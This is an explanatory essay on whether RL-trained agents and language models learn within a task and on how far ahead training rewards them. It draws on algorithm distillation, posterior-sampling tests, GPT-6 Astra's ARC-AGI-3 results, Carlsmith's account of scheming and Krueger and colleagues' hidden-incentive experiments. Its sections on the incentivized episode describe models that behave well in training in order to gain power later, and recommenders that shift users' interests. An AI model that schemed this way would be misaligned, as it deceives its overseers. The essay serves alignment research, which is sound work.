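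## Inner learning and how far ahead training rewards the agent for looking

An agent that does better on later attempts may contain a learning process, and training may have taught it to give up reward now for more later. An agent can have either property without the other.

### Four explanations for a better second attempt

An agent that fails to find the target in a maze, returns to the start with its memory intact and then succeeds may have done so for several reasons. It may have been lucky, because it chooses its moves partly at random and may have chosen better ones the second time. This is called resampling, and it doesn't depend on the first attempt. The agent may also follow a fixed retry routine, such as searching the right-hand side of the maze after any failure. It may recognize a known type of task. If training included both open mazes and mazes with locked doors, one attempt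 is enough to reveal the type, and the agent can then use a strategy stored in its weights. Or it may use evidence about this particular maze, for example by remembering which corridors were dead ends.

A researcher could separate these explanations by swapping the record of the first attempt for a different one before the second attempt begins:

| Explanation | What the agent uses from its first attempt | Records that would improve its second |
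|---|---|---|
| Resampling | nothing | none |
| Fixed retry routine | the fact that it failed | any failed attempt, even at another game |
| Recognition of a task type | the kind of maze | an attempt at any maze of that kind |
| Updating on this instance | the layout it saw | an attempt at this maze |

A false record can also mislead the agent, so the researcher should look at where the agent goes as well as whether it succeeds. If the record comes from another maze with a target in the north-east corner, and the agent heads for that corner, it is using the record's details. The false-feedback experiment of Gehring and colleagues made part of this comparison for code, but it changed the type of error and its details together.

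Recognition and updating can be hard to tell apart. In the four-box example, an agent that finds the full box has updated on evidence, but it has also recognized one of only four instances, all seen many times in training. Success on such a task doesn't show that the agent could learn something its training never covered.

### A simple rule in a dark room

Researchers disagreed over this point when DeepMind introduced algorithm distillation. Laskin, Wang and colleagues recorded the learning histories of reinforcement learning agents over many episodes, then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict each action from the history before it (*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, 2022). With its weights fixed, the transformer improved from episode to episode on new tasks. Some readers took this as strong evidence of a mesa-optimizer.

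*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a simpler explanation. In Dark Room, one of the test environments, the agent has to find a goal square in a 9-by-9 grid. Each of the 81 possible goals is a separate task, and the goal stays in the same place between episodes. An agent could do well by returning to the square where an earlier episode ended in a reward, and wandering if none had. This requires no planning and no judgement about how much exploration is worthwhile.

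The rule could also explain why a transformer trained only on expert runs failed on new goals. Every expert episode ended in a reward, so the transformer saw no failures and couldn't learn to respond to them differently. According to the post, success on a harder test would have been strong evidence of a general learning algorithm, for example if a transformer trained on Dark Room had learned to collect keys and unlock boxes.

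The post shows that this rule would be enough, but not that the transformer follows it. An agent that did follow it would count as doing inner learning, because it would be using evidence about this instance with its weights unchanged, though the rule is very narrow. ORBIT's improvement in Mastermind, a game it hadn't trained on, comes closer to the test with keys and boxes, although Mastermind resembles some of its training games.

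In the discussion below the post, its author predicted that learning in context would remain "a rounding error" compared with learning in training, because a context could hold only the last few episodes. That limit is now much less severe. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement for the model, reports 96.3% on a test of finding particular items in contexts of 512,000 to 1 million tokens. It also describes a coding tool that lets the model keep notes and search its earlier contexts. Most abilities may still come from training, but context length is no longer a strong reason to expect that.

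One alignment researcher argued that training should be expected to produce inner learning, because the training algorithm can adjust the weights only after the agent has acted and received a reward. If acting well within an episode depends on something the agent must find out during that episode, the model has to do the learning itself. A critic replied that the timing of updates isn't the fundamental reason, since an algorithm could update the weights after every step, and a network trained this way on bandits would probably still learn to adapt.

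The critic also objected that responding to observations needn't involve anything like a reinforcement learning algorithm. The first researcher gave the example of predicting what a person will write next, which requires a model to work out from the prompt what the person is trying to do. The critic accepted that this was learning in the everyday sense, but still saw no need for an inner reinforcement learning algorithm. The critic seems right, because the argument from timing gives a good reason to expect some form of inner learning but doesn't establish which form. The argument also applies to a single long episode, not only to a trial.

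### Good results from an imperfect learner

Even when an agent clearly updates on evidence, its success doesn't show what kind of algorithm it uses. It might use posterior sampling, of which Thompson sampling is the standard example. A posterior sampler keeps a probability for each possible task instance, picks an instance at random according to those probabilities, and takes the best action for that instance. After finding one of the four boxes empty, it would open each of the other three with probability 1/3.

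Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind COBALT, tested this idea in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* on transformers trained to solve bandits. In training, the transformer is given a record of pulls and rewards and has to name the best lever. Earlier theoretical work had shown that this training would produce posterior sampling if the network were expressive enough and the data unlimited. To test whether it does in practice, Chen and colleagues derived two conditions that a posterior sampler must meet.

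The first is that different records containing the same evidence must lead to the same choice. In a simple bandit, the evidence is the number of pulls and the total reward for each lever. Chen and colleagues therefore sorted the records by reward, which changes only the order. In a separate test, they replaced each lever's rewards with new ones that had the same average.

The second condition is that the agent must not expect its own choices to shift in a particular direction. If *D*ₙ is the record after *n* pulls and π(*a* | *D*ₙ) is the probability of choosing lever *a*, then

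E[π(*a* | *D*ₙ₊ₘ) | *D*ₙ] = π(*a* | *D*ₙ),

where the model itself predicts the next *m* pulls and rewards. Suppose it now chooses lever A with probability 0.6. Half of its predicted futures might raise this to 0.9 and the other half lower it to 0.3, which still averages 0.6. If the average were 0.7, the model should already favour A more strongly than it does. The original transformer doesn't predict rewards, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that do.

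All three models failed every test of the first condition. One variant also failed every test of the second condition, and the other failed all but two. Chen and colleagues then rebuilt the original model and one variant so that the order of the record couldn't affect them. These versions passed the sorting test by design but failed all the others. Yet in one type of bandit, a variant lost about as little reward as Thompson sampling.

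A model can therefore perform like an ideal learner while updating in a different way. A model that fails these tests may still be learning. For example, an agent that gives more weight to recent rewards would fail the sorting test while still using what it had seen. Each test used 5,000 samples, enough to detect small departures from the ideal, so the tiny *p*-values show that the departures are real but not that they are large. These were small transformers trained on bandits with correct answers, so language models trained by reinforcement learning may behave differently.

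### GPT-6 Astra in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how well an agent adapts to unfamiliar games. The agent receives no instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Humans can solve all of the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 with the Standard harness, software that connects every company's model to the games in the same way. With this harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects.

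ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At the same reasoning setting, Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 98.6%, and its best result at any setting was 99.9%. The same changes had helped an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

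Resampling can't easily explain why memory helps so much. Astra also doesn't seem to succeed by trying moves until something works, since with the second harness it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. In one game, its notes recorded the lengths of coloured mechanisms and the coordinates of the controls that changed them. In a maze game, this time with tools for running code, it wrote a navigation program, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. The notes and program contained details specific to each game, so Astra was probably updating on evidence, unless it had seen the same games in training. It may also have recognized familiar kinds of puzzle. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

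OpenAI has published little about the training behind this ability. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says in general terms that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. The launch announcement mentions "targeted training for professional environments" but doesn't describe the method. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for European regulators, lists data sources. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that other models played a significant role in supervising the training.

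None of these accounts explains what OpenAI resets between episodes, how many attempts a rollout contains, or whether a reward covers more than one episode. Astra's score is strong evidence of adaptation, but it could result from long single episodes, multi-episode trials, ordinary text prediction, or a combination of these.

### Where the incentivized episode ends

An agent can learn within a task without any reward for looking ahead, so whether it learns is a separate question from the length of time over which training rewards it. The original transformer in the posterior-sampling tests was trained only to predict the best lever from a given record, so it had no incentive to pull a lever for information.

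How far ahead training rewards a model for looking matters for alignment because of the possibility of scheming, in which a model behaves well during training in order to gain power later. Such a model has goals that extend beyond the episode, so researchers need to know where an episode ends. *Two concepts of an "episode"*, part of Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023), distinguishes two meanings. The intuitive episode is whatever natural unit a developer chooses to reward and call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training directly pressures the model to optimize. It includes a later consequence only if that consequence can affect the weight updates.

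If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, because nothing that happens afterwards can affect the updates. It is usually much shorter, but it may be longer than the intuitive episode. For example, a developer might treat the prediction of each token as an episode, but a transformer's computations at one token also feed into its later predictions. Training adjusts those computations for both purposes, so the model can learn to prepare for later tokens.

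Standard agentic training scores and resets each rollout separately, so the two kinds of episode roughly coincide. In a multi-episode trial, each run still looks like an episode, but the incentivized episode is the whole series of runs. Training then directly rewards the agent for giving up reward in one run to earn more in the next, as in the box example.

The incentivized episode limits what training directly rewards, but it doesn't limit the goals a model may acquire. Carlsmith gives the example of a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. It might learn to want coins over all time, and that goal could earn just as much reward in those ten minutes. He also accepts that a longer-term goal could sometimes earn more reward, for instance if a supervisor rewards actions that seem likely to increase a company's long-term profit.

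One commenter called the concept of the incentivized episode confused, and thought Carlsmith had ruled out by definition some kinds of training pressure that might only be rare. The definition is awkward in the profit example, where training favours a model that pursues later profit. Carlsmith still leaves that profit outside the incentivized episode, because the updates respond to a prediction about the future rather than to the future itself.

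### A game against one's past self

The incentivized episode is harder to identify when a developer keeps the agent's memory but scores each episode separately, as Yang and colleagues did in one version of MAGE. An action can then affect later rewards, but the algorithm gives it no credit for them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a very small test for this kind of situation. The agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

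| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but cooperating raises the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the algorithm should optimize only the current round's reward. The agent passes the test if it mostly defects. If it mostly cooperates, training has rewarded it over a longer period than the designer intended.

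With REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, agents almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even when selection was based on only one round. This was apparently because an agent that cooperated in one round had probably also cooperated in the previous round and was now receiving the benefit.

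To isolate the effect of a longer period, Krueger and colleagues replaced this selection with an outer loop that maximized the total reward of the last *T* rounds. This setup is the closest counterpart to a multi-episode trial, and its agents cooperated only when *T* was greater than 1. In a three-round trial that starts after a defection, defecting throughout earns −1.5, while cooperating twice and then defecting earns −0.5. With a discount of *g* between rounds, cooperating is worthwhile whenever *g* is above 0.5, so LaMer's default of 0.6 would be just high enough to favor it.

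The agent in this test has no memory, and its policy is a single probability of defecting, so it can't learn anything about a task instance while its weights are fixed. An outer loop can still train it to give up reward for a later gain.

The algorithm can also matter without any outer loop. Q-learning estimates the average reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. In 10 of 30 runs, it settled on cooperating most of the time, even though its discount factor was also zero. An agent that keeps cooperating usually benefits from having cooperated in the previous round, which makes cooperation look better than it is. But this happened only when Krueger and colleagues started the agent with a bad experience of defecting and a first round that followed cooperation. Otherwise, Q-learning always learned to defect.

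GRPO is a policy-gradient method, so these results give some reason to expect that scoring each episode separately will keep the incentivized episode short, even if the agent's memory persists. The evidence is limited because the agent was very simple, and Carlsmith was unsure how far the result extends to other forms of training. Developers can also add an outer loop unintentionally. For example, a team that trains several models and keeps the one with the highest success rate over three attempts is selecting for performance over all three. Carlsmith expects this kind of selection to be much weaker than training the weights directly.

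Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping, in which they moved agents between copies of the environment so that the benefit of one agent's cooperation went to another. Cooperation fell to nearly its level without population-based training, though with small populations and frequent selection it sometimes remained as high as 20%. Resetting the environment and the memory between rollouts has a similar effect, because an agent can't benefit later from a change that the reset has undone. In a simulated news service, however, population-based training made recommendation systems change their users' interests faster, and context swapping didn't prevent this.

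### A longer span without a reset

A multi-episode trial lets training credit an action for rewards in later episodes, but only until the trial ends. The trials used so far with language models are short. An ORBIT trial has at most 30 steps, while a single software-repair episode can last hundreds. If such an episode has one final reward and no discount, training can favour an action that sets the agent back at first and helps only hundreds of steps later.

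Retries in a long single episode extend the period in the same way, as in the version of the box example where only the last pick counts. So a developer who wants to limit how far ahead training rewards an agent for looking has to check which later rewards count towards each action, even if they avoid multi-episode trials.

Training on trials might still teach an agent, as retries do not, that it will have more opportunities after a run ends. Such an agent might use a single test run to gather information for a second run that never comes. This could explain LaMer's weaker first attempts in MineSweeper and WebShop, but they may only reflect less practice. Telling the agent before its first attempt whether a second will follow could help distinguish these explanations. If its first attempts improve when it expects no second, it has learned to give up reward in one run for the sake of the next.
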